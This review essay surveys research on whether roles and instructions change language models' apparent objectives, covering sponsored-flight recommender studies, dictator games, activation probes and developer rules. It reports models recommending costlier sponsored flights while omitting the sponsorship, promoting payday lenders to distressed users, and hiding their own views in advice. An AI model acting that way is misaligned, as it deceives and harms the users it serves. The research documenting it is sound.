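Qwen and Claude moved towards the highest total. GPT moved away from it with artificial ratings but did not reliably change with film ratings. The models can apply both rules, since they made no mistakes in 1,500 trials that specified which one to use. Chance is also unlikely to explain the larger shifts. Repeating an identical prompt changed the chosen option in 8% of cases for GPT, 20% for Claude and 10% for Qwen, but random changes in both directions largely cancel out in an average.

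Qwen's shift of more than 20 points looks like a change in its objective, from protecting the less satisfied person towards maximizing the total. The delegating prompt also asked for an explanation, which may have caused the shift instead of the authority it gave the model, since a sum of ratings may be easier to justify. That authority was also limited, because the model only recommended an option and the users could reject it.

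### Advice that hides the model's own ranking

A model can have a clear preference and leave it out of its advice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, six models first had to pick a side on 220 contested questions. In a new conversation, a user who leaned towards one side then asked for help. On public policy, Muse Glimmer 30B took a strong position on 73% of the questions when it had to choose, but it stated no view of its own in the 282 policy replies that the researchers scored. About 88% of its policy replies reached no verdict.

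Ministral 14B followed the user's leaning on policy questions almost perfectly. Yet a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could still identify the side the model had picked in a forced choice, with 88% accuracy against a baseline of 53%. This is direct evidence that a model's ranking can stay the same when what it tells the user changes. It is less direct evidence about authority, because the requests for help also revealed the user's leaning, while the forced choice did not.

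### Assistant, agent and third-person wording

*Inside you are many wolves* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses three versions of a question that come close to isolating the effect of authority. Someone has baked a cake and asks how it tasted. The model is told the taster's honest opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". In the assistant version, the taster asks the model, "What should I say?" In the agent version, the model is the taster and is asked, "What would you say?" In the third-person version, the model predicts what a named person would most likely say.

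Murthy and colleagues fitted a model of polite speech to the answers. It assumes that a speaker chooses among replies by their total utility:

$$U=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

The three terms measure how well the reply conveys the true opinion, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it presents the speaker as someone with a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The weights ω (omega) represent how the speaker trades off these terms. A higher weight on kindness in the assistant version than in the agent version would suggest that the role had changed the apparent objective.

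Murthy and colleagues averaged the published weights over the three versions, so the weights can't be used to answer this question. Their main comparisons concern reasoning and training. The model is asked for advice in the "should" version, a choice in the "would" version and a prediction in the "most likely" version. A model might advise a friend to be honest and still predict that most people would be polite.

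Averaging could hide real differences, because grammatical person matters in related tasks. In *CLASH* (2025), models did significantly worse on high-stakes dilemmas in the first person than in the third, and in most settings a stated value steered their answers more strongly in the third person. Similarly, in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), assigning utilitarian values to models moved their political positions by an average of 5.37 points with third-person wording and 3.67 with first-person wording. One exception in *CLASH* was steering models towards safety over self-esteem, where first-person wording worked particularly well, probably because their training had already emphasized safety.

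## Whether a recommender serves the customer or the company

In the portfolio experiment, the recommender served "our valuable customers", which leaves open whether it should benefit the customer, the company or both. The prompt told it to choose what the customer would like, but didn't specify what to do if a different choice would earn the company more. This didn't matter in the experiment, because the imaginary company gained nothing from either asset. It does matter on a travel site or in a shop, where the company often earns more from some choices than from others.

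Suppose a travel site offers two flights with similar schedules, one for $600 that pays no commission and one for $1,350 that pays 10%. The second flight costs the customer $750 more and earns the company $135. A model that serves the customer should recommend the first flight. A model that serves the company's short-term revenue should recommend the second, if the customer is likely to buy it. A model that values a dollar equally for both sides should still recommend the first, because the company's gain would exceed the customer's loss only if the commission were above about 56%. Recommending the second flight therefore gives the company's revenue more weight than the customer's money.

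### Sponsored flights

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models handle such conflicts. They derived seven ways a model could put the company first from the philosopher Paul Grice's norms of cooperative conversation, by which speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the listener needs. The model could recommend a sponsored product over an equally good, cheaper one, or bring up a sponsored product when the customer has already chosen another. It could describe the product falsely or in flowery language, hide a flaw, or not disclose the sponsorship. It could also send the customer to a paid service for a task it can do itself, or recommend a service that is likely to harm them.

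*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with the same prompts and describes the main test in detail. The model acts as an assistant on a flight-booking site that has a sponsorship agreement with three randomly chosen airlines. The system prompt encourages the model to favor these airlines but doesn't require it to. A customer asks for help getting to Mumbai, and the model can offer two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700.

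Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, they did so in 64% of trials when the customer seemed well off and 49% when the customer seemed poor. Larger models recommended the sponsored flight less often than smaller ones in the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, but more often in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference on average, although individual models may have changed in opposite directions.

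In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the model knew of a more expensive sponsored flight. The table gives results for five models, averaged over both kinds of customer and, where available, over answers with and without reasoning. The last three columns are based only on replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

| Model | Recommends the sponsored flight | Interrupts a booking to mention it | Describes it more favorably | Leaves out its price | Leaves out the sponsorship |
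|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 96% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 71% | 64% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 36% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 19% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 2% | 0% | 98% |

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any model's replies. The models favored the sponsor in other ways, and a model that did well on one measure could do badly on another. Grok praised the sponsored flight almost every time but often disclosed the sponsorship. Claude gave the flight's price and hardly ever praised it, but almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Claude's rate of interruptions is uncertain, because the article's text gives 28% for poorer customers and 50% for richer ones, while its table gives 56% and 69% for the same conditions.

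These percentages also depend on which model classifies the replies. Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same 1,000 replies from the main test. GPT-4o counted a sponsored recommendation in 47% of them, gpt-oss-120b in 65% and GPT-4o-mini in 71%. The classifications differed even more on disclosure. In the booking test, GPT-4o classified 33% of all replies as concealing a sponsorship, while gpt-oss-120b classified only 5% that way. Differences between the tested models are more reliable than any single rate, provided the same model classifies all the replies.

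### Obedience or an interest in profit

The travel blog View from the Wing objected, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the study shows only that models follow instructions, and that the researchers equate the best flight with the cheapest, although a wealthy customer might gladly pay more for a better airline. The second objection is weak here because the researchers chose the sponsors at random, so the sponsored airline was no better on average, and a fare more than twice as high needs some justification.

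The first objection has more force. A human clerk whose employer asked for the same favor to its partners would probably do it too. Wu and colleagues' own analysis also suggests that the models were not pursuing the company's profit. They gave some models the commission rate and the customer's wealth, and fitted a version of the logit choice model:

$$P(\text{sponsored})=\sigma\!\left(\alpha+\beta\,\frac{c_n-c_s}{w}+\gamma\,r\,c_s\right)$$

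Here *c*<sub>s</sub> and *c*<sub>n</sub> are the prices of the sponsored flight and the other flight, *w* is the customer's wealth, *r* is the commission rate, and σ converts any number into a probability. The weight β measures how much the customer's extra cost, as a share of their wealth, affects the choice, and γ measures how much the commission affects it. The constant α measures any leaning towards the sponsored flight that doesn't depend on the extra cost or the commission.

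If a model's apparent objective included the company's profit, γ should be clearly positive, and the model should be more likely to recommend a $1,350 flight for a commission of $270 than for one of $13.50. But Wu and colleagues found that models responded less consistently to the commission than to the customer's cost. This may be partly because models that nearly always recommend the sponsored flight can hardly recommend it more often when the commission rises.

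Maier and colleagues repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 trials for each combination. They report how often the model recommended the sponsored flight:

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

A commission twenty times as high had practically no effect on how much GPT-3.5 Turbo favored sponsored flights. The model seems to have given a fixed bonus to the flights the company asked it to favor, regardless of how much the company would earn. The customer's wealth had a large effect, mostly between $500 and $5,000, because someone with $500 can't afford the sponsored flight.

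Maier and colleagues also treat their estimate of α, 0.81, as a close match to the original 0.86. The match is probably accidental, because the original values look like probabilities. They all lie between 0 and 1, and for Claude 4.5 Opus, α and both weights are 0, which the formula would turn into an even chance of recommending the sponsored flight. An α of 0.81 in the formula means a 69% chance, well below 86%.

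### Loans and homework

The models' behavior in two further tests is harder to explain as obedience, because the company told them to promote sponsors only when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". In one test, a student asked for help with a math problem, and the sponsors were paid study services. All ten models in this test tried to solve the problem themselves, which made a paid service unnecessary, but many still promoted one. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

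In the other test, a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested them. The other nine models, including GPT-5.1, which had ignored the study services, suggested the lenders in at least 60% of replies. If the loans harm such customers, as Wu and colleagues assume, these models favored the sponsor in ways their instructions did not allow. The models may instead have misjudged the loans as helpful.

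Maier and colleagues found even higher rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. However, the researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count as promotion. They read 30 random replies and estimated that such errors were below 2%, but that sample is too small to support the figure. Even if none of the 30 was a warning, the true share could be almost 10%.

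### What a customer's request can change

Maier and colleagues also tested what customers can do about sponsored recommendations. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message in the main flight test and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the share of sponsored recommendations.

| The customer asks the model to | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
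| (No added request) | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Drop the site's persona and act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and not discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request to take on a new role was the least effective. It made little or no difference in three of the twelve models, which seemed to treat it as role-play and kept favoring the sponsor. The word "independent" implies loyalty to the customer but doesn't give the model a rule for choosing between the flights.

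The last two requests both tell the model to pick the cheapest flight, so their success is not very surprising. The article's title attributes the success to the table, but the request for the table also makes price the criterion, so the experiment can't show whether the table mattered. The request to disregard the sponsors is more informative because it removes the company's preference without telling the model what to choose instead. Given that request, the models nearly always recommended the cheaper flight, which suggests that they serve the customer by default in this task and that the site's encouragement overrode that default.

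Maier and colleagues tried these requests only on flights, so none has been shown to fail against harmful products. They argue that the payday loans are an exception because someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers, and that only the model's safety training can protect such a customer. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI kept its ranking of developers above users when it revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and called the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

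A firm order from a travel site to recommend its partners would therefore outrank a customer's request to ignore them. The customers' requests may have worked so well because the site only encouraged the model to favor sponsors, which left it free to follow the customer's wishes. When the customer asked the models to disregard the sponsors, OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b still recommended the sponsored flight in 13% of trials, the highest rate of the twelve models. Maier and colleagues attribute this to how strongly it follows system prompt instructions. Both studies also tried telling models to serve only the company, but neither combined that instruction with a customer's request to ignore the sponsors.

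OpenAI also sets limits that no developer can override. In the 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI described these root-level rules as mostly prohibitions against contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm, violating laws or undermining the ranking of instructions. Mowshowitz reports that the new version puts more emphasis on private information and applicable laws. The legal limit could matter for recommenders. Wu and colleagues point out that US law forbids deceptive advertising, and that regulators have applied this to rankings that look objective but depend on payment. A shop can therefore have a model openly promote its partners, but the Spec may forbid the model from presenting paid placements as impartial advice.

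In cases between these, much depends on the shop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that developers and users can change. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised transparency about the important rules behind its models' behavior, but only in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encouraged outside developers to do the same, but said "we do not require it". OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so a clear rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

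Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, sets a similar order. Claude should generally treat a business that builds on it like a fairly trusted employer and follow its reasonable instructions, even without stated reasons. The business may restrict or adjust what Claude does for users, but it may not turn Claude against them. Whatever its instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests. A travel site could therefore probably ask Claude to suggest partner airlines first, but not to mislead customers about the price. The rules are less clear about a sponsorship that the customer never asks about.

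### Stating whom the model serves

The label "recommendation system" doesn't specify whether the model may favor a partner's product, how much more the customer may pay for it, whether to disclose the commission, or what to do when the customer asks for a competitor's product. A developer can specify all of this in a few sentences, such as "Recommend what suits the customer best. If a partner's product is as good and costs no more, you may suggest it first. Always mention that we earn a commission. If the customer has already chosen, complete the purchase."

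Telling a model to serve the customer may not be enough to make it do so. Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, only in the company's, or in both equally. Most models moved in the intended direction, but many were still far from putting the customer first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, when it didn't reason first, recommended it much less often under all three instructions, even the one to serve only the company.

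In Maier and colleagues' replication, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials when it had no instruction about whom to serve, 26% when told to serve only the customer, 35% when told to weigh both sides equally and 47% when told to serve only the site. When the customer asked for the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate fell further, to 13%, or to 0% with the comparison table. A specific criterion seems to work better than a general instruction to serve the customer, although here the criterion came from the customer and the instruction from the site.

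To check whether such an instruction works, a company would have to measure how well the recommended products suit its customers rather than rely on bookings. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit travel assistants, points out that a model can raise sales either by finding better matches or by steering customers towards products with higher commissions. Booking figures would rise in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one happened.

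Still, there are good reasons to give businesses some latitude. A shop pays for its assistant, and few customers expect the assistant to recommend a rival's products. The shop may also have information the model lacks, such as which supplier handles refunds well. Commissions can pay for a service that customers would otherwise have to buy. A company that wants its customers to return has a reason to treat them well, so its interests and theirs overlap more in the long run than in a single sale.

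OpenAI gives developers "broad latitude" because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business to competitors. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company also argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey, based on its own view of what is good for society, would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A travel site's choice of partners seems a poor reason to take on that role.

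The argument from competition depends on customers noticing how an assistant treats them. In Wu and colleagues' booking test, models that mentioned the sponsored flight left out the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average, and customers can't leave a site over an arrangement they don't know about. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that policymakers should ensure either that AI agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent works for a corporation. The second option would let a shop keep a sales assistant as long as customers know it is one. Disclosure would help less for someone who urgently needs cash and has no time to compare lenders, which is why the case for giving companies latitude is weakest when the product is harmful.

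## Whether a role changes the objective or only the behaviour

Telling a model to serve the customer can change which flight it recommends. The instruction may have changed how the model weighs price against other factors, or the model may only be following the instruction while its trade-offs stay the same everywhere else. The same uncertainty applies to telling a model to act as a human or as a recommendation system.

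### Three views of what a role does

On the new-objective view, a role gives the model a different set of aims. Language models learn from text by many people, and to continue a text well they have to infer what its writer wants. A role instruction specifies which character is speaking, and that character's aims then guide every choice, including choices the instruction doesn't mention. The helpful assistant users normally encounter is also a character, which developers have made the default, and on this view the model has no objective beyond those of its characters.

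On the stable-objective view, training fixes one set of trade-offs in the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its answers. A role instruction changes the model's vocabulary, the facts it assumes about its situation and what it is allowed to do, but not its weights. A model told to act as an accountant may give different reasons for splitting a bill evenly than one told to act as a poet, but both split it evenly. Even different choices can come from the same objective, as when a model recommends one pair of shoes but would buy another because nobody will check the order.

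On the view that the model has no objective, it has learned many patterns of response, and each prompt triggers some of them. A utility function may fit the answers perfectly, as it does for a habit of splitting evenly, but it summarizes the answers to one kind of prompt and doesn't predict the answers to other kinds.

| | Harmless rewording | New role | New task in the same role |
|---|---|---|---|
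| New objective | Trade-offs stay the same | Trade-offs change | The changed trade-offs carry over |
| Stable objective | Trade-offs stay the same | Reasons and assumed facts change, trade-offs don't | Same trade-offs as in every other role |
| No objective | Choices can change as much as with a new role | Choices change | Nothing carries over reliably |

### Sharing money with another player

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open-weight models, mainly using the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a proportion *p* of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a purely selfish Player A offers nothing.

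The researchers described the game in three ways: they asked the model to advise Player A, told it "You are Player A", or had it divide a pot between itself and the user. The average offers below come from their regression coefficients, for prompts that didn't ask for reasons.

| Average offer | Advises Player A | "You are Player A" | Shares with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
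| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Several models make generous offers when they decide but low ones when they advise Player A. The low offers may have nothing to do with the role, because only the advisory prompt includes the reminder that "Player A's objective is to get the highest possible number of points". A model that follows this reminder should offer nothing. Surprisingly, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 still advised Player A to give away half the pot.

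The other two prompts state no objective but still produce different offers. Mistral Small 3.1 gave Player B 44% but the user only 16%, while Llama 4 Maverick was more generous to the user. These prompts differ in grammatical person and in who receives the money, and only the "Player A" version calls the situation a bargaining game.

To turn offers into an apparent objective, Cook and colleagues used a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With slightly different letters, the value of an offer to Player A is

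$$v(p)=(1-p)-a\,\max(1-2p,\,0)-b\,\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

The first term is the share that A keeps. The weight *a* measures aversion to having more than the other player, and *b* measures aversion to having less. When A offers less than half, raising the offer by one percentage point lowers A's share by one point but narrows the gap between the players by two. The best offer is therefore exactly half if *a* is above 0.5 and zero if *a* is below 0.5. Offers in between, such as 30%, can appear only as noise.

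The estimates of *a*, converted from logarithms, are between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 3 always offered zero, so there was nothing to estimate. For people, Cook and colleagues cite average weights of 0.42 and 0.49. Fehr and Schmidt used the letters for the two weights the other way round, so it isn't certain which human figure belongs to which weight, but both are far below the estimates for most of the models.

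The size of the pot made almost no difference to the offers, as we would expect from a stable trade-off. But a single set of weights doesn't fit all the prompts. The estimate of 1.5 for Mistral Small 3.1 implies an even split, which matches its offers as "Player A" but not the 16% it gave the user.

### Disguising the game

Cook and colleagues also disguised the game while keeping the deciding player's payoffs the same. In one version, a currency trader can offer an institution a discount of *p*, and if the institution declines, the trader sells at the full market price. In another, the model helps a landlord decide how much to reduce a tenant's rent.

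The disguises had large effects. Both Llama 4 models stopped offering anything in the currency versions. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 had both advised Player A to give away half, but they suggested rent reductions of about 22% and about 16%. Gemma 3 instead rose from nothing to 13%.

The researchers give social distance as one explanation, because people share less with strangers than with those they know. The evidence for this is weak. In a version about selling leftover yen, changing the buyer from a best friend to an acquaintance made no noticeable difference.

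Their other explanation is that the disguise stops the model from recalling research on such games. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted". This is a good reason in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here Player A loses nothing if the offer is refused. Some of the apparent fairness may therefore come from imperfect recall of research on the ultimatum game.

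The size of these changes seems to favor the no-objective view. But the disguises also change facts that a stable objective could respond to. For example, many people would share a windfall with a stranger, while hardly anyone would sell currency to a bank at half price.

### Personas and steering

Personas changed the offers much less. Cook and colleagues gave seven models 60 fictional American personas, with details such as age, education, job and temperament, and collected about 25,000 offers per model. In six of the models, the persona explained less than 6% of the variation in offers. The personas mainly changed the models' reasoning. For example, as an accountant named Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% and appealed to its professional values.

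The stable-objective view predicts this result, but the test is easy to pass. The descriptions didn't specify how generous each person was, and real accountants and secretaries may well share money similarly.

Gemma 3 was the exception. Its offers were no longer always zero, and the persona explained 65% of the variation in them. Moving the description between the system prompt and the user's message changed its average offer by about 18 percentage points.

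The researchers also changed the offers without changing the prompt. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it processes text, for pairs of prompts about the currency trade that differed by only a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". The difference in activations gives a direction, called a control vector, which they added to the activations while the model played the ordinary dictator game. Pushing in the "rational" direction moved offers towards zero, and pushing in the "fair" direction moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 shared the pot when the push was extremely strong.

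A difference between two role sentences in one task therefore influenced choices in another, which supports the view that a role can set a trade-off that also applies in other tasks. But these sentences state the trade-off explicitly, unlike the labels "human decision maker" and "recommendation system".

The same methods worked less well in a job search. Each day, the model could accept a permanent job at the wage on offer or collect unemployment benefits and wait for a better one. Cook and colleagues used its decisions to estimate a discount factor, where 0.5 means income tomorrow counts half as much as income today. Most average estimates were between 0.2 and 0.8, and the estimates varied widely even with the same model and wording.

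Presenting the same problem as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset changed the estimates even more. The discount factor of Mistral Small 3.1 rose from about 0.18 to 0.64, while that of Phi 4 fell from about 0.58 to 0.20. Personas had almost no effect, even on Gemma 3. Control vectors for risk worked on Phi 4 but not on Gemma 3. All versions told the model to collect as much money as possible in total, so a low discount factor may reflect poor planning rather than a preference for early income. Of these results, the shift under the job-search story best fits the view that the models have no objective.

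### Stable rankings, unstable strengths

Buchanan and Foster's portfolio menus let researchers separate what a model prefers from how strongly it prefers it. In an open-weight model, researchers can record the internal scores for "A" and "B" instead of inferring utilities from choices. These scores take the place of utility in the logit formula, so the gap between them can stand for a difference in utility.

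This reading holds only if scores rise with utility at the same rate on every menu and everything else in the prompt affects all the options equally. Models often violate the second condition by scoring an option higher because of its position, so Buchanan and Foster presented each menu in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose a portfolio's true lead is 1 and being listed first adds 2 to an option's score. The portfolio leads by 3 when it comes first and by −1 when it comes second, which averages to the correct lead of 1.

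With this correction, all twelve models always ranked one portfolio above another if it had both a higher return and less risk. They also rarely preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 14% of the relevant cases, and no other model did so in more than about 4%.

The strength of their preferences was much less stable. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than the first two shouldn't affect the odds between them. If it changes the odds by a factor of *r*, Buchanan and Foster give the model a score of 2/(1 + *r*), so 1 means no change. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.92, GPT-4o 0.30 and Gemma 4 0.12, which correspond to factors of about 1.2, 6 and 15. A factor of 15 hardly matters if the model favors one portfolio by a thousand to one, but it can reverse a close decision.

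A low index doesn't necessarily mean that the trade-off is unstable, because the index also falls as preferences get stronger. When Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of one model to have the same risk aversion but increasingly large gaps between scores, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.50. Gemma 4 has the lowest index of the twelve, yet its estimated risk aversion hardly changed across three wordings of the question (0.0045, 0.0044 and 0.0050).

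Llama 3.1 8B has the highest index, but its estimates for the same three wordings were 0.0091, 0.0002 and 0.0058. These estimates imply that it would choose a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% over a 12% return with a standard deviation of 40% under two of the wordings, and the reverse under the other. An extra percentage point of return raised an option's score by only 0.04, compared with 1.48 in Gemma 4, so there was little preference for the wording to change.

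Irrelevant details matter most in close decisions. In the seven open-weight models, an option's position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better in every respect. It decided 14% of choices between a higher return and a lower risk, and 42% when the two portfolios had about the same estimated utility. If a role changed only close decisions, its effect would therefore be hard to distinguish from the effect of a change in wording.

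Fine-tuning, or further training that adjusts a model's weights, can give the model a specific objective. Buchanan and Foster trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk aversion of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045. On menus the models had not seen in training, the estimates were 0.00009 and 0.0046. They contrast this with prompting, whose effect lasts only as long as the prompt is present, though a prompt can still give a model a complete objective during that time. The new menus posed the same kind of portfolio question as the training menus, so the test doesn't show that the less risk-averse model would also buy less insurance.

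Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, support the no-objective view more directly. They asked models 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then had them choose in concrete cases. The share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the general and concrete questions by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers conclude that minor changes to a prompt can often reverse a model's choice.

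Some of these changes, however, were not minor. In one concrete case, saving the five means that a self-driving car hits two people instead of one, which can matter to anyone who weighs the numbers. Another general question is whether people value looks over money in a partner, but in the concrete version the model chooses as "Peter". A model with a fixed objective could answer these questions differently without contradicting itself.

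### Preferences inside the model

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for the objective in the model's activations. They gave Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks, such as a math problem and a request for a story, and had it choose one to complete. From its choices among 6,000 tasks, they estimated a utility for each task, without a persona and under six personas.

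Adding "You are a helpful assistant" to the prompt barely changed the model's utilities, which had a correlation of 0.975 across 200 tasks with those from prompts without a role. Distinct personas, including a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort and a villain who enjoys cruelty, changed them much more. No two of the seven sets of utilities (six personas and the default) had a correlation above 0.51, and the villain's had a correlation of −0.15 with the default's.

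These results seem to favor the new-objective view, but the persona prompts describe at length which tasks each character loves and hates, so the model was to some extent following stated preferences. The assistant prompt states no preferences, but it names the role the model already plays. The "human decision maker" prompt differs from both because it gives the model a new identity without stating any preferences.

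The evidence from inside the model is more informative. Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict how much the model in its default role would prefer a task. On new tasks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the estimated utilities. They applied the same probe while the model played the villain. A probe that detected only the default preferences should have had a correlation of about −0.15 with the villain's utilities, but the correlation was 0.24. This is weak but positive, as expected if the probe tracked the villain's preferences. For every pair of the seven personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than the similarity between their utilities would suggest.

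The researchers also used the probe's direction to change choices. They added it to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from the activations for the other's. Depending on the strength and sign of this change, Gemma's chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%. Averaged over the personas, the range was about 5% to 95%. The personas therefore seem to share part of a mechanism that ranks tasks differently for each persona. The same kind of steering had no comparable effect in the larger Qwen 3.5 122B.

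If the default objective persisted beneath every persona, the probes' errors should lean towards the default preferences. Gilg and colleagues applied probes trained on one persona to a second persona, then removed the part of the predictions that the second persona's utilities explained. The remainder had a correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's preferences and only 0.29 with the default preferences. After they also removed the training persona's influence, what was left resembled several personas, including the default, but was slightly closer to the mathematician than to the default. This is evidence against a hidden default objective, at least for choosing tasks in this model, though a linear probe could miss an objective that the network stores nonlinearly.

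Results for trained personas are mixed. A probe from the default Qwen model failed almost entirely on a version trained to be sadistic (a correlation of −0.10), and a probe from the sadistic version did no better on the default model (0.05). In Llama 3.1 8B, the default probe beat the similarity baseline for all eleven trained characters. How much of the mechanism survives a change of character may depend on the model and on how developers make the change.

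### How far a role moves the model from its default

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped where a model's default character sits among other characters. They told three open-weight models to play 275 roles, asked them questions in each role, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work, and averaged the activations for each role.

The main direction in which the roles differed was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and consultants, evaluators and reviewers were at the other, close to the default assistant. Gemma 2 had almost the same direction before it was trained as an assistant, so the distinction probably comes from the human text in its earlier training.

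The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between a model's average activations as the default assistant and its average activations when fully playing other roles. Models in roles near the assistant end typically still identified themselves as language models. For example, a model playing a lawyer would describe itself as a language model that could give legal advice. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made models more likely to adopt the role completely, and pushing further often produced a mystical or theatrical style. Emotional conversations could also move a model away from its default without any role instruction. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the default character.

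A recommendation system is more like a consultant or a reviewer than a ghost, so a recommender role may leave a model close to its default, while a human role with its own life and tastes could move it further. But the axis measures how much a model sounds and behaves like an assistant, not how it trades risk against return. The accountant Kathleen had a name and a profession and still offered nearly half the pot.

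### Recovering known preferences

The studies so far infer a model's objective without knowing the true one. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) instead gave models known priorities and tried to recover them from the models' choices. Their 24 persona profiles varied the importance of the model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment.

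The models then played three games that set these aims against each other. In a public goods game, players pay into a pot that benefits everyone. In a collective-risk dilemma, players must together contribute enough to avert a probable loss. In a common-pool resource game, each player can take from a shared stock that the group may exhaust. The models also completed 15 standard tests of the same priorities.

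A player's moves don't directly reveal its priorities. A player that values the environment may still overfish a lake because it plans only one round ahead, and a player that cooperates may do so only to get others to cooperate in return. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated priorities together with several kinds of imperfect decision-making, including short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move and random lapses.

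The recovered priorities broadly matched the instructions, although their exact weights varied with the model, the game and the priority. Estimates from one game also helped predict choices in the others. This is evidence against the strong form of the no-objective view, under which nothing should carry over from one game to another.

Estimates from the standard tests, however, did not consistently predict play in the games. A parameter estimated from a single artificial task, such as dividing points between two assets, may therefore poorly predict what the same model does elsewhere. The success across games also has a simpler explanation than a new objective, because the personas stated the priorities and a model could have reapplied the same sentence in each game.

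### What would count as a changed objective

A role changes a model's apparent objective if the new trade-offs carry over to tasks that the role sentence doesn't mention. Suppose a model divides points between assets with a risk aversion (ρ) of 0.5 as a human and 2 as a recommender. At those values, a coin toss that pays $100 or $25 is worth a sure $56.25 to the model as a human and $40 as a recommender. If the role has changed the objective, the model should choose the toss over a sure $48 as a human, and the $48 as a recommender. As a recommender, it should also be more willing to pay for a refundable ticket or choose a steadier supplier. If the two roles differ only in dividing points, the role has changed only how the model does that task.

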